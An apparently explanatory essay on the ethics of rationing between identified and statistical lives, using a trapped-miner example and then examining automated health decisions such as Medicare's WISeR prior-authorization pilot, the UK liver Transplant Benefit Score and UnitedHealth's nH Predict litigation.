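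Stefánsson goes further and proposes that chances of survival have decreasing marginal moral value, meaning that the better someone's chances already are, the less it matters to improve them by a given amount. Many people hold a similar view about welfare, that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Stefánsson illustrates his proposal by setting the moral value of a person's chance of survival equal to the square root of that chance.

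Raising the trapped miner's chance of survival from 0 to 1 adds 1 unit of value. Raising another miner's chance from 0.98 to 0.995 adds about 0.0075, or 0.75 across all 100 miners. The company should therefore choose the rescue, although it saves fewer lives on average. The answer changes if there are more miners or if they are in greater danger to begin with.

| Miners who would benefit | Change in each one's chance of survival | Average lives saved | Moral value | Better option |
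|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% to 99.5% | 1.5 | 0.75 | Rescue |
| 133 | 98% to 99.5% | About 2 | Just over 1 | Improvements |
| 100 | 50% to 51.5% | 1.5 | 1.05 | Improvements |

With square roots, saving the trapped miner is worth almost two statistical lives when everyone else is fairly safe, and less when the others are also in serious danger. Stefánsson considers this an advantage, because a poor country where many people are likely to die soon should give less priority to expensive rescues than a rich one.

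Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, questions whether chances have this kind of value. "Why isn't living itself the relevant good here, rather than chances of living?" A miner who dies is not much better off for having had a good chance of surviving. Stefánsson answers that having a chance can be good for a person even if it comes to nothing. Many people share this intuition about lotteries. If two patients need the same kidney, tossing a coin seems better than just choosing one of them, even though one will die either way.

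The theory also implies that it can be worth paying to move a danger from one person to another. Nir Eyal, a philosopher who opposes favouring identified people, imagines someone at a power station during the Blitz who notices a streetlamp left on. German pilots will probably bomb the house beside it. Switching off the lamp is expensive, and the city is so crowded that the bombs will hit another house instead. Stefánsson accepts that there is a moral reason to switch it off if chance then determines which house is hit, because the residents of the lit house would no longer face almost certain death. He admits that some readers will find this hard to accept.

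Żuradzki raises a different problem, which also applies to Daniels. Suppose one miner is trapped in the east tunnel and four in the west, and all five will die without help. The company can either save the man in the east for certain or save one of the four in the west, without knowing which. Giving four men a 25% chance each seems to distribute chances more fairly than giving one man a 100% chance, so the theory would favour the person nobody can identify. Stefánsson also accepts this result. Since all five are in equal danger, he does not regard the example as a case of identified against statistical people.

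If four people are in one lifeboat, one is in another, and rescuers can reach only one boat, the square-root rule used in the mine calculation recommends a lottery that gives the four a 94% chance and the one a 6% chance. Many people would just save the four. Stefánsson therefore suggests that increases in a person's chance of survival may become more valuable again close to certainty, so that going from 99% to 100% might matter more than going from 59% to 60%.

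But the 100 miners are also close to certainty. To satisfy Stefánsson's suggestion, the last percentage point must be worth about 30% more than its square-root value, and the rescue is still better with that increase. If the last percentage point is worth twice its square-root value, the two options are almost equal. Stefánsson says he cannot specify how large the increase should be, so his theory supports the rescue in this example only if the increase is fairly small.

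### The equal worth of lives

Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler gave the best-known argument on the other side in 2009. They were discussing whether to spend limited HIV funds on treating people with AIDS or on preventing new infections, which could save more lives. They argued that every life has equal worth, and that a life saved by prevention is just as real as one saved by treatment. If so, the company should improve safety, because saving 1.5 lives is better than saving one.

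Ruth Macklin and Ethan Cowan rejected this conclusion for HIV in 2012. They argued that the rule of rescue, the duty to meet urgent needs, and priority for people who are worse off together outweigh the aim of preventing the most deaths. *Treatment, Prevention, and Bad Bioethics* (2012), a blog post, defends Brock and Wikler on each point. The rule of rescue may describe how people feel without justifying those feelings. Treating urgent cases first makes sense in a temporary shortage, when the others can safely wait, but in a permanent shortage those who wait will die. And, as Brock and Wikler point out, people who become infected because there was no prevention programme will one day be as badly off as today's patients.

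This last reply is persuasive against the view that the trapped miner matters more because his death will come sooner, but it is less effective against arguments about risk. In *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, Frick directly disputes Brock and Wikler's claim, and Stefánsson accepts that all lives have equal worth. The company would treat any of the 101 miners the same way if he were the one trapped. Equal worth rules out valuing the trapped miner more as a person, but it does not prove that only the average number of deaths matters.

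Hare also thinks we should help the larger number, although he sees some reason to favour identified people. He starts from the idea that when we do wrong, we often wrong a particular person. If the company rescues the trapped miner, it does something very good for him. If it improves safety instead, there may be no fact about which of the 100 would otherwise have died. In that case, it has done something slightly good for each of them but nothing very good for any of them. Other things being equal, Hare prefers giving one person the large benefit. But he holds that the obligation to help two statistical people is stronger than the obligation to help one identified person, so his argument matters mainly when the numbers are equal.

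Żuradzki objects that the distinction is arbitrary. Hare's reason for preferring the rescue disappears if the next accident will happen because a beam has already cracked above one miner's usual place of work, since there is then a fact about whom the improvements would save. The reason still applies if the accident depends on a truly random event. The company cannot tell these two situations apart, so it is hard to see why its duties should depend on the difference. Żuradzki concludes more broadly that public decision-makers should treat identified and unidentified people alike, though he grants that people who learn about the bias may respond by giving less.

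### Deciding as if with full information

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) reject the idea that a choice is right because it gives everyone better prospects. In their example, two boys will soon go blind unless a stranger treats them. One medicine would leave both boys with considerably impaired sight. The other would leave one boy with excellent sight and the other with severely impaired sight, and each boy is equally likely to get the better result.

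On a scale where excellent sight is worth 1, the considerable impairment is worth 0.8 and the severe one 0.65. The risky medicine gives each boy an expected value of 0.825, which is better than the certain 0.8 from the equal medicine. But Teresa cares especially about whoever ends up worst off. If she knew which boy would be unlucky, she would choose the equal medicine for his sake, whether he was Adam or Bill. She therefore already knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it would be irrational to choose anything else.

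Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply this reasoning to breast cancer screening. In 2009 a US task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the harms slightly outweighed the benefits for each woman. But the advice would also mean that more women died early from undetected cancer. They argue that a public body with a duty of fairness should not treat a small expected benefit to each woman as enough to justify a policy.

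Their principle applies only when the same option would be best whatever the facts turn out to be. In the mine, full information might show that the improvements would save nobody, in which case the company should choose the rescue, or that they would save two men, in which case many people would choose the improvements. The principle therefore gives no answer. But suppose engineers know that the improvements will save exactly two of the 100 miners, though not which two. Anyone who would save two known miners instead of one should then choose the improvements. Ex ante contractualism still favours the rescue, because it discounts each miner's claim to the improvements by his 2% chance of being saved.

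The principle is compatible with Daniels's concern about fair chances, because Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow the description of an outcome to include whether the person who lost had a fair chance of winning. Teresa might then accept some inequality between the boys because each had the same chance of excellent sight. The company could likewise consider whether the miner who dies ever had a chance of rescue.

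### How far the two sides disagree

Daniels first thought the preference for identified victims had no moral force. By 2012, arguments on both sides had convinced him that reasonable people can disagree about it. That left the question of how policy should take the disagreement into account, and one possible answer is a fair procedure.

The disagreement is fairly narrow. Nobody discussed here thinks the company should rescue one miner if that meant letting a million others die. Frick avoids that conclusion by adding a second kind of moral reason, and Stefánsson's calculation begins to favour the improvements at about two lives. Daniels and Hare would give priority to the trapped miner only when the numbers are close to equal. The example is difficult because 1.5 lives lies in the range where these views conflict. Many health decisions fall outside that range. Sinclair cites an estimate that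 the same money could buy 10 QALYs through dialysis or 1,197 through campaigns to help people stop smoking, a difference that a modest preference for people in immediate danger could not justify.

### Forecasting who will be trapped

Now suppose that one AI system controls both the rescue and safety budgets, and uses sensors and shift records to forecast accidents. Previously the company knew only that each of the 100 miners had a 2% risk of dying. The system now forecasts that two miners, Owen and Malik, will certainly die in accidents unless the company improves safety, and that the other 98 are safe. The improvements would cut Owen's and Malik's risks to 25% each, so they would still save 1.5 lives on average.

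In practice, the company would first try to keep Owen and Malik out of the dangerous tunnels, but if other miners had to take their places, this might only move the danger, as in Eyal's streetlamp example. In this example, the company has no cheaper way to protect Owen and Malik.

| Argument | 100 miners at 2% each | Owen and Malik named |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of rescue | Rescue | Probably rescue, since only the trapped miner's death is imminent |
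| Ex ante contractualism | Rescue (1 against 0.015) | Rescue (1 against 0.75) |
| Daniels's tie-breaker | Improvements | Improvements |
| Stefánsson's view, with square roots | Rescue (1 against 0.75) | Improvements (1 against 1.73) |
| Equal worth | Improvements (1.5 lives against 1) | Improvements (1.5 lives against 1) |
| Full information | No answer | No answer, unless the forecast also shows whom the improvements would save |

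Ex ante contractualism depends on ignorance of the victims' identities more than any of the other arguments. Naming Owen raises his claim from 0.015 to 0.75, although nothing in the mine has changed. A slightly better forecast could reverse the answer. If the system predicted with certainty that the improvements would save both men, two people would each have a claim of 1. The rule of rescue depends on ignorance in a different way, because once Owen and Malik are identifiable, only the timing of their deaths distinguishes them from the trapped miner.

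Stefánsson's answer also changes, but for a different reason. He is concerned with people's real chances, which may differ from what the evidence suggests. If a cracked beam already threatened Owen, he never had a 98% chance of survival, and the company's first calculation was mistaken. The forecast corrects the figures without changing anyone's claim. Daniels's concern with concentrated risk works in much the same way, because it applies whether or not anyone knows about the danger. The argument from equal worth depends only on the average number of lives each option would save, so it is unaffected by who knows what.

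Better forecasts also make ignorance harder to use as a justification. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if Teresa could easily find out which boy would lose, she should do so. She could not justify the risky medicine to Bill by saying she had not checked. A company that switched off its forecasts to keep Owen's claim small would be in the same position. On Frick's view too, ignorance would probably be no excuse if a forecast were easy to get. Żuradzki worries that Frick's theory makes the rightness of a decision depend on how willing the decision-maker is to learn more.

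More information is not always a reason to change a decision, though. Rüger imagines two vaccines that will each fail for a different group of 1,000 children. Nobody knows who is in either group, so officials choose a vaccine at random. If they then learn the names of the children it will fail, they should not switch, because that would just sacrifice the other group. The same problem could arise in a mine if the company can reinforce only one of two tunnels. A system that favoured whichever miners it had most recently identified might keep switching tunnels as new forecasts arrived.

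Stefánsson offers a way to tell when a new decision is justified. After a fair lottery for a kidney, the hospital should not hold another one just because the loser now has no chance. The lottery has settled the two patients' claims, and nothing else has changed. A tunnel collapse does justify a new decision, because it gives one miner a much stronger claim. An AI system that updates its forecasts every hour would need to distinguish a new event, such as a collapse, from a better estimate of an existing danger.

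### Choosing the rule before the accident

A system that controls both budgets can also plan for rescues before anyone needs one. A BMJ blog post describes an institutional duty of rescue, under which organisations look for patterns in emergencies and ask how to prevent the next one. Suppose the company must decide in advance what to do when a miner is trapped. All 101 miners know that a collapse will trap one of them, but not which one.

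Each miner's overall risk of death is about 1.98% if the rule is to pay for the rescue, and about 1.49% if the rule is to improve safety and leave the trapped miner to die. Every miner has better prospects under the safety rule, so ex ante contractualism supports it. Once the tunnel collapses, the same theory implies that the company should break the rule, because the trapped miner now has a claim of 1 and nobody else has a claim of more than 0.015. Stefánsson also holds that a miner sent underground by a fair lottery should have priority once he is trapped. The argument from equal worth supports the safety improvements both before and after the collapse.

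A company can tolerate this conflict when different people make the two decisions. Its board adopts the safety rule, and the manager at the mine asks for an exception. If a single system makes both decisions, its designers must choose whether it keeps the rule after the collapse or abandons it. Forecasting makes that choice harder. If the system can identify the miner who will be trapped even before the company adopts a rule, the safety rule is no longer in everyone's interest, and that miner can object to it before the collapse.

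## Automated review and matching systems in use

Health services and insurers already use software that applies a general rule to one patient at a time. In six US states, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. In the UK, a formula ranks the people waiting for a liver whenever one becomes available. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, uses a program to predict how long older patients will need nursing care after a hospital stay. A group of patients and families is suing the company over its use.

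### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the part of the programme that the government runs directly, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. The few exceptions include implanted spinal stimulators and recurring ambulance rides (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, added more than a dozen procedures to these exceptions in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS plans to run this pilot, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), until the end of 2031.

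The procedures include steroid injections for back pain, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS considers them prone to fraud or overuse. It excluded emergency care and any service that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed.

Suppose a doctor in New Jersey wants to give a 70-year-old man a steroid injection for his back. The doctor sends the man's diagnosis, scans, recent notes and treatment history to Genzeon, which reviews requests in that state. Genzeon may use AI to help check them against Medicare's coverage rules, and normally has three days to answer. CMS wants companies to approve requests automatically where they can, but a clinician must review every refusal.

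If Genzeon refuses, the doctor can send more evidence any number of times and ask to discuss the case with another clinician. The doctor can also give the injection anyway and bill Medicare. If Medicare then denies the claim, the doctor or the patient can appeal.

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the pilot does not change what Medicare covers. The rules still come from statutes, regulations and published national and local decisions about particular treatments. But in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before the pilot took effect.

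Both descriptions can be right. The companies did not write the rules, but they decide whether a patient's records satisfy them. Medicare's basic test, whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary", leaves room for judgement. One company handles each state, so its reading of a vague rule applies to everyone there who asks for approval, and a company in another state may read the same national rule differently.

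Authority has partly merged here, but the other parts of the merger claim have less support. CMS did not know about the man in New Jersey when it adopted the rules, so information about individuals has not reached the policy level. The company's official test does not weigh his injection against what the money could do for someone else. On answerability, a clinician has to review the refusal and the man can still appeal, although both protections depend on his doctor receiving an explanation of the decision.

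### How the companies earn their money

Medicare pays its regular regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, whatever they decide. It pays the WISeR companies a percentage of the savings from their reviews. The GAO found that CMS calculates those savings from requests that "did not result in a paid claim".

Suppose, using invented figures, that a treatment costs Medicare $2,000 and the company receives 10% of the savings. The company earns nothing if it approves the request, and $200 if it refuses and Medicare never pays. If the patient wins an appeal, the company loses the $200. But if only five of every 100 wrongly refused patients win an appeal, a wrong refusal still earns the company $190 on average. A patient who gives up on the treatment has no denied claim to appeal, so the company keeps its share.

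CMS has tried to counteract this incentive by making the companies bear the cost of reviewing repeated requests and limiting them to one payment per patient, however often the doctor resubmits. It also audits decisions, cuts the pay of companies that perform badly and may expel those that make many errors. Whether these penalties outweigh the $190 depends mainly on how many wrong refusals the auditors catch. The incentive would be the same if the companies employed only human reviewers.

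Doctors have financial incentives too. Yaver (2026) is highly critical of WISeR in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but sets out the argument for it, that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order too many. CMS adds that unnecessary procedures expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection, and that a doctor who gets approval first can expect Medicare to pay. It also planned to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules.

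### Delays and disputed refusals

Much of the evidence about WISeR's first months comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. In September, the EFF released about 1,000 pages, including contracts, internal status reports and complaints from doctors and other providers. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the EFF that the records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients.

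A second release, in October, included letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson describes these complaints:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter on 6 February. Some had waited 23 days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had not sent any decision letters to doctors or patients by the time CMS found out in late February.
- Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned whether its pattern of denials followed the pilot's guidance.
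- Innovaccer, in Ohio, was supposed to open an online portal on 5 January and missed even the extended deadline of 5 February. CMS threatened to withhold its pay.

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and told CMS it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter, which had joined about a month after the others, blamed a rushed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews.

In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the survey. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients describe the pilot as "horrendous" and full of red tape.

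Most of these are failures of administration. A company that uses no AI can also fall behind with its letters or open a website late. Virtix's pattern of denials is the most likely sign of an AI error, but clinicians misapplying the guidance could also have caused it. To find out, CMS would need each company's approval rate and a record of what the software recommended before a clinician reviewed each case. Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS in June asking for more information (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

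### The fall in treatment

In November 2026, researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota published the first study of the pilot, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country in 2024, 2025 and the first half of 2026. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than trends elsewhere would have predicted, and the other treatments in the study nearly 20% less often.

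So doctors gave about 150 fewer injections for every 1,000 they would otherwise have given. A company may have refused some requests. In other cases the doctor may have decided not to request approval, the patient may have given up, or the request may still have been waiting when the study ended. The gap between the pilot states and the others was largest in the first three months, when CMS was complaining about backlogs, and smaller in the next three. This fits the idea that delay caused part of the fall, though doctors may also have learned how to get requests approved.

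The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If most of the 150 injections would have done nothing, the pilot saved Medicare money and spared patients a useless injection, but if most would have relieved pain, it left patients worse off. Health records could help answer this if researchers followed the patients long enough to see who returned with worse symptoms or needed surgery.

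The study also measures the whole pilot and not the effect of AI. On the same day, the six states got prior authorization, reviewers who earn a share of the savings, and encouragement to use AI. A trial that separated the three would need at least four groups of states:

| Arrangement | What a comparison with the row above would measure |
|---|---|
| No prior authorization | |
| Prior authorization by human reviewers on a fixed fee | Prior authorization itself |
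| Prior authorization by human reviewers who earn a share of savings | Payment |
| Prior authorization by AI and human reviewers who earn a share of savings | AI |

The published comparison covers only the first and last rows. Prior authorization alone could account for most of the fall, because paperwork discourages even requests that the reviewer would have approved.

Prior authorization operates on a much larger scale in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, reports that these insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023, against fewer than 400,000 in traditional Medicare. They denied 3.2 million requests, or about 6%. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Roughly 2.8 million denials were not appealed,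 and nobody knows how many of them an appeal would have reversed. The figures also do not isolate the effect of AI, which some of the insurers were already using.

WISeR was still running in November 2026, but its future was uncertain. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate voted along party lines in July against ending it. The Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill in June to cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Hanson notes that the next spending bill could therefore halt the pilot. CMS has said it may add more states and treatments.

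### Offering livers in the UK

No health service can simply buy more livers, so a system that offers them has to compare patients directly.

Before 2018, regional schemes in the UK put the sickest patients first, using a simple score based on a few blood measurements. The NHS replaced them with a national list and a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain what happens when a liver becomes available:

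1. For each patient on the list, the formula predicts how long that person would live without a transplant.
2. It predicts how long the same person would live with this particular liver.
3. It subtracts the first figure from the second to get the person's score.
4. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If that offer is declined, the liver goes to the next patient on the ranking.

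The formula uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient. Narayanan and colleagues call it AI because its weights come from data and it is too complicated for a doctor to calculate in their head. A reader commenting on the essay objects that it is an ordinary statistical method. The label matters little to the merger claim, since the software executes policy in real time either way.

### Why younger patients score low

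This formula tends to favour older people because it counts only the years of life added within the next five years. A formula that counted all added years should favour the young, who have more years to gain. The invented figures below show how the five-year limit can have this effect.

| Patient | Years expected without a transplant, out of the next five | Years expected with one, out of the next five | Score | Years gained over a lifetime |
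|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 62 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Woman of 31 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 30 |

The man gets the offer, although the woman would gain three times as many years. Her youth counts against her because it helps her survive without a transplant, and the formula leaves out nearly all the time a transplant would give her. The developers chose a five-year period because they had no data for a longer one.

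The limit also undermines the formula's main purpose, which was to move the NHS from ranking patients by urgency to ranking them by benefit. About 85% of patients live for at least five years after a transplant, so the formula predicts about 4.5 years with a transplant for most groups. Their scores are therefore about 4.5 minus the years they would live without one, and the ranking still depends mostly on who would die soonest.

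In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group described a risk to young patients in general. The warning concerned statistical people, and nothing changed. In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the case of an identified patient, Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She had discovered by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She finally learned how it treated younger patients from a web calculator built by a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, and his team.

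Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, "no matter how ill". A 2024 study in *The Lancet* confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

### What the developers changed

The NHS revised the formula in 2022, but to correct a different error. The original version predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. For most of the first three years, patients with cancer rarely got offers through the score. The developers had used separate models for patients with and without cancer, based on different groups of people, so neither model looked wrong by itself. Researchers found the mistake only when they ran simulated patients through both.

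The developers have defended the scheme as a whole. According to the same reader's comment, Raj and colleagues replied in *The Lancet* that it had reduced deaths on the waiting list. They added that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. That is a reason for caution about some young patients, but not about someone like Meredith, whose illness is genetic. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old one, but suspect that this is because of a national list and better predictions of urgency. In a 2024 paper, the developers discussed the five-year limit without mentioning its effect on the young.

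Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies. The NHS could collect data over a longer period, adjust the formula so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, or stop using age. The first would be the most faithful to the scheme's stated aim, but data cannot settle how much priority the young should have, and the change could greatly disadvantage older patients. If the formula counted lifetime gains, the 31-year-old would score 30 and the 62-year-old 10, and older patients might rarely reach the top of the list.

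Some patients' objections concern the cause of a person's liver disease, which the formula leaves out. Trivedi reported that they found the age bias especially unfair because younger people are more often born with liver disease or develop it in childhood, while older patients more often develop it through drinking and other habits. No committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking, and Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation favours values that are easy to calculate, such as years of life.

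### Declining a liver

A surgeon can decline a liver on a patient's behalf, for example because it is in poor condition or the wrong size. The liver then goes to the next patient in the formula's order, so the surgeon does not choose who gets it. Surgeons also cannot override the score. Meredith's doctors could not have raised her priority even if they thought the score underestimated her need, and she found no way to appeal.

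This scheme supports more of the merger claim than WISeR does. Valuation has merged almost completely, because a single set of weights expresses the national policy and ranks each patient, with no separate judgement of what would be best for Meredith. Answerability has merged too, because her doctors did not make the ranking and the officials who approved the formula never considered her. Authority remains partly separate, because the Liver Advisory Group, an NHS committee, can change the formula and the software cannot. The formula uses detailed information about individuals, but the committee can set it without seeing any of that information.

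The loss of doctors' discretion also has a benefit. The UK formula, like the American MELD score, stops persuasive doctors from moving their own patients up the list. But its errors about cancer and age affected patients throughout the country for years.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

In 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in the same position.

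The suit concerns nH Predict, a program belonging to UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving hospital. Medicare covers the stay only if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only in such a facility. The legal rule for coverage does not mention a predicted number of days.

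The two sides disagree about how the prediction affects that decision. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator is unsure whether a patient still qualifies, it says, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case and decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan patients' discharge and to help choose when to review whether a stay should continue.

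Even on this account, the prediction can influence what happens. Suppose nH Predict estimates that two women with similar injuries will need 14 and 24 days. A coordinator who schedules reviews by these estimates will review the first woman's eligibility ten days before the second's. The physician may judge the first woman's case fairly, but she has to justify her stay at a point when nobody is questioning the other woman's.

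The plaintiffs allege much more, namely that UnitedHealth used the program in place of physicians to deny care. These are the main statements about the case and their status:

| Statement | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict replaced physicians in decisions to deny care | Plaintiffs | Allegation, which the court has not decided |
| Patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed | Plaintiffs | Allegation |
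| Only physicians deny care, and they do not rely on nH Predict | UnitedHealth | The company's position, with sworn statements from staff |
| naviHealth aimed to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days | The news site STAT, from internal documents | Press report |
| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled | Senate investigators | Finding of a 2024 staff report, not of a court |

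The 90% figure covers only denials that patients appealed, though some news stories and social media posts have called it an "error rate". If 0.2% of 10,000 denied patients appeal and 90% of those who appeal win, 18 people get a reversal and 9,980 never appeal. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials among the rest could be far below 90%. But some of the 9,980 may have been too ill to fight a decision that was clearly wrong.

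The rise in the denial rate is also difficult to interpret because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and nH Predict at the same time, in July 2019. The new staff, procedures or targets could have raised the rate even if nobody had used nH Predict. Medicare Advantage insurers receive a set payment for each member, so they had a reason to shorten stays long before they had software to predict how long stays would last.

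The alleged 1% target matters most for the merger claim. Suppose a coordinator has ten patients and nH Predict predicts 17 days for each, or 170 in total. If the target applies to the total, the ten stays can add up to at most 171.7 days. When one patient needs 25 days, the other nine have to leave a combined 6.3 days earlier than predicted. The coordinator is then dividing a budget among identified people at the point of care, although no policy describes the predictions as a budget. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the plaintiffs prove this, they will have shown that managers turned the program's estimate into a rule by enforcing it.

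### The latest stage of the case

In 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the Lokken case because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the plaintiffs continue with two claims based on their insurance contracts. UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. The court will not decide whether Lokken needed more care, and the plaintiffs could win without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong.

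The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how its internal AI review board oversaw the program, but it does not have to disclose the program's underlying source code, data, rules or medical guidelines. The magistrate judge expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

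The latest dispute is over the plaintiffs' claim, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the reviews they were promised. UnitedHealth wants to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Minute Entry* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota records that on 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

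*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for asking the court to approve a class action and December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. These dates may have been pushed back, since the judge told both sides at the September hearing to propose new ones. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. The *Scheduling Order* (2025) in that case gave both sides until 22 December 2026 to finish their written arguments about a class action.

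### Requiring a clinician to make denials

Lawmakers and regulators have responded to such cases mainly by requiring a human to make or review each denial. WISeR has this rule, and federal regulations for Medicare Advantage require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity. In guidance from February 2024, CMS added that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end a patient's care based on that prediction alone.

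Some states have similar laws for the insurers they regulate. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. It also forbids insurers to use software that bases its decision solely on group data, since a patient's recovery may differ from that of thousands of similar people in a database. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review a denial personally and use independent judgement.

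These laws let software approve a treatment with no human involved but require a person to review denials, because a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can harm a patient. The laws do less about delay, since a request that sits unanswered for 23 days is not a denial and nobody has to review it.

Requiring human review also doesn't ensure that the review is careful. In a separate suit against the insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the case. A doctor working at that speed could still comply with a rule that requires only a doctor's signature on each denial.

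A reviewer does not provide the loyalty that Levinsky wanted from a patient's own doctor, because the reviewer works for the payer and usually sees only a file. In WISeR, the reviewer's employer earns more when Medicare pays less. The reviewer can still provide a valuable check by noticing that the software has misread a scan or ignored an unusual complication, but someone else has to argue for the patient.

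Regulators could test whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes. They could require payers to record what the software recommended, how long the clinician spent on the case and whether the clinician disagreed. If clinicians overruled only one in 10,000 recommended denials, either the software was very accurate or the clinicians were approving its output without thinking. To find out which, a regulator could have independent doctors review 1,000 of the denied cases without seeing the original decisions. If those doctors would have approved 300, the clinicians had missed many mistakes.

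## Fair procedure when a rule decides cases directly

Independent doctors can tell a regulator whether a payer's refusals follow its coverage rules, but not whether the rules share out care fairly, because thoughtful people disagree about what fairness requires even when they agree on the medical facts. In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin therefore proposed that health services and insurers concentrate on making rationing decisions through a fair process. Their framework, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions, which they wrote with committees in mind. Each becomes harder to meet when software decides requests as they arrive.

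### Disagreement about principles

Several countries with universal health care first set up national commissions to write principles for rationing, but the principles were too general and unclear to settle real cases, as Daniels recounts in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2000). Reformers then turned to how decisions are made, and the creation of NICE was part of this shift.

Daniels treats three disputes as typical:

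- How much priority should the sickest patients have if treating other people would produce more health overall?
- When should small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few?
- Should everyone have a fair chance of treatment, or should it go to those who would gain most?

The bioethicist Annette Rid illustrates the third dispute with an example adapted from Daniels. Some patients with advanced cancer have only one option left, a costly form of chemotherapy that gives about 60% of them another two months of life. One committee member wants to spend the money on treatments that work better. Another wants to give desperate patients a last chance. A larger trial would not settle their disagreement, because they already accept the same figures.

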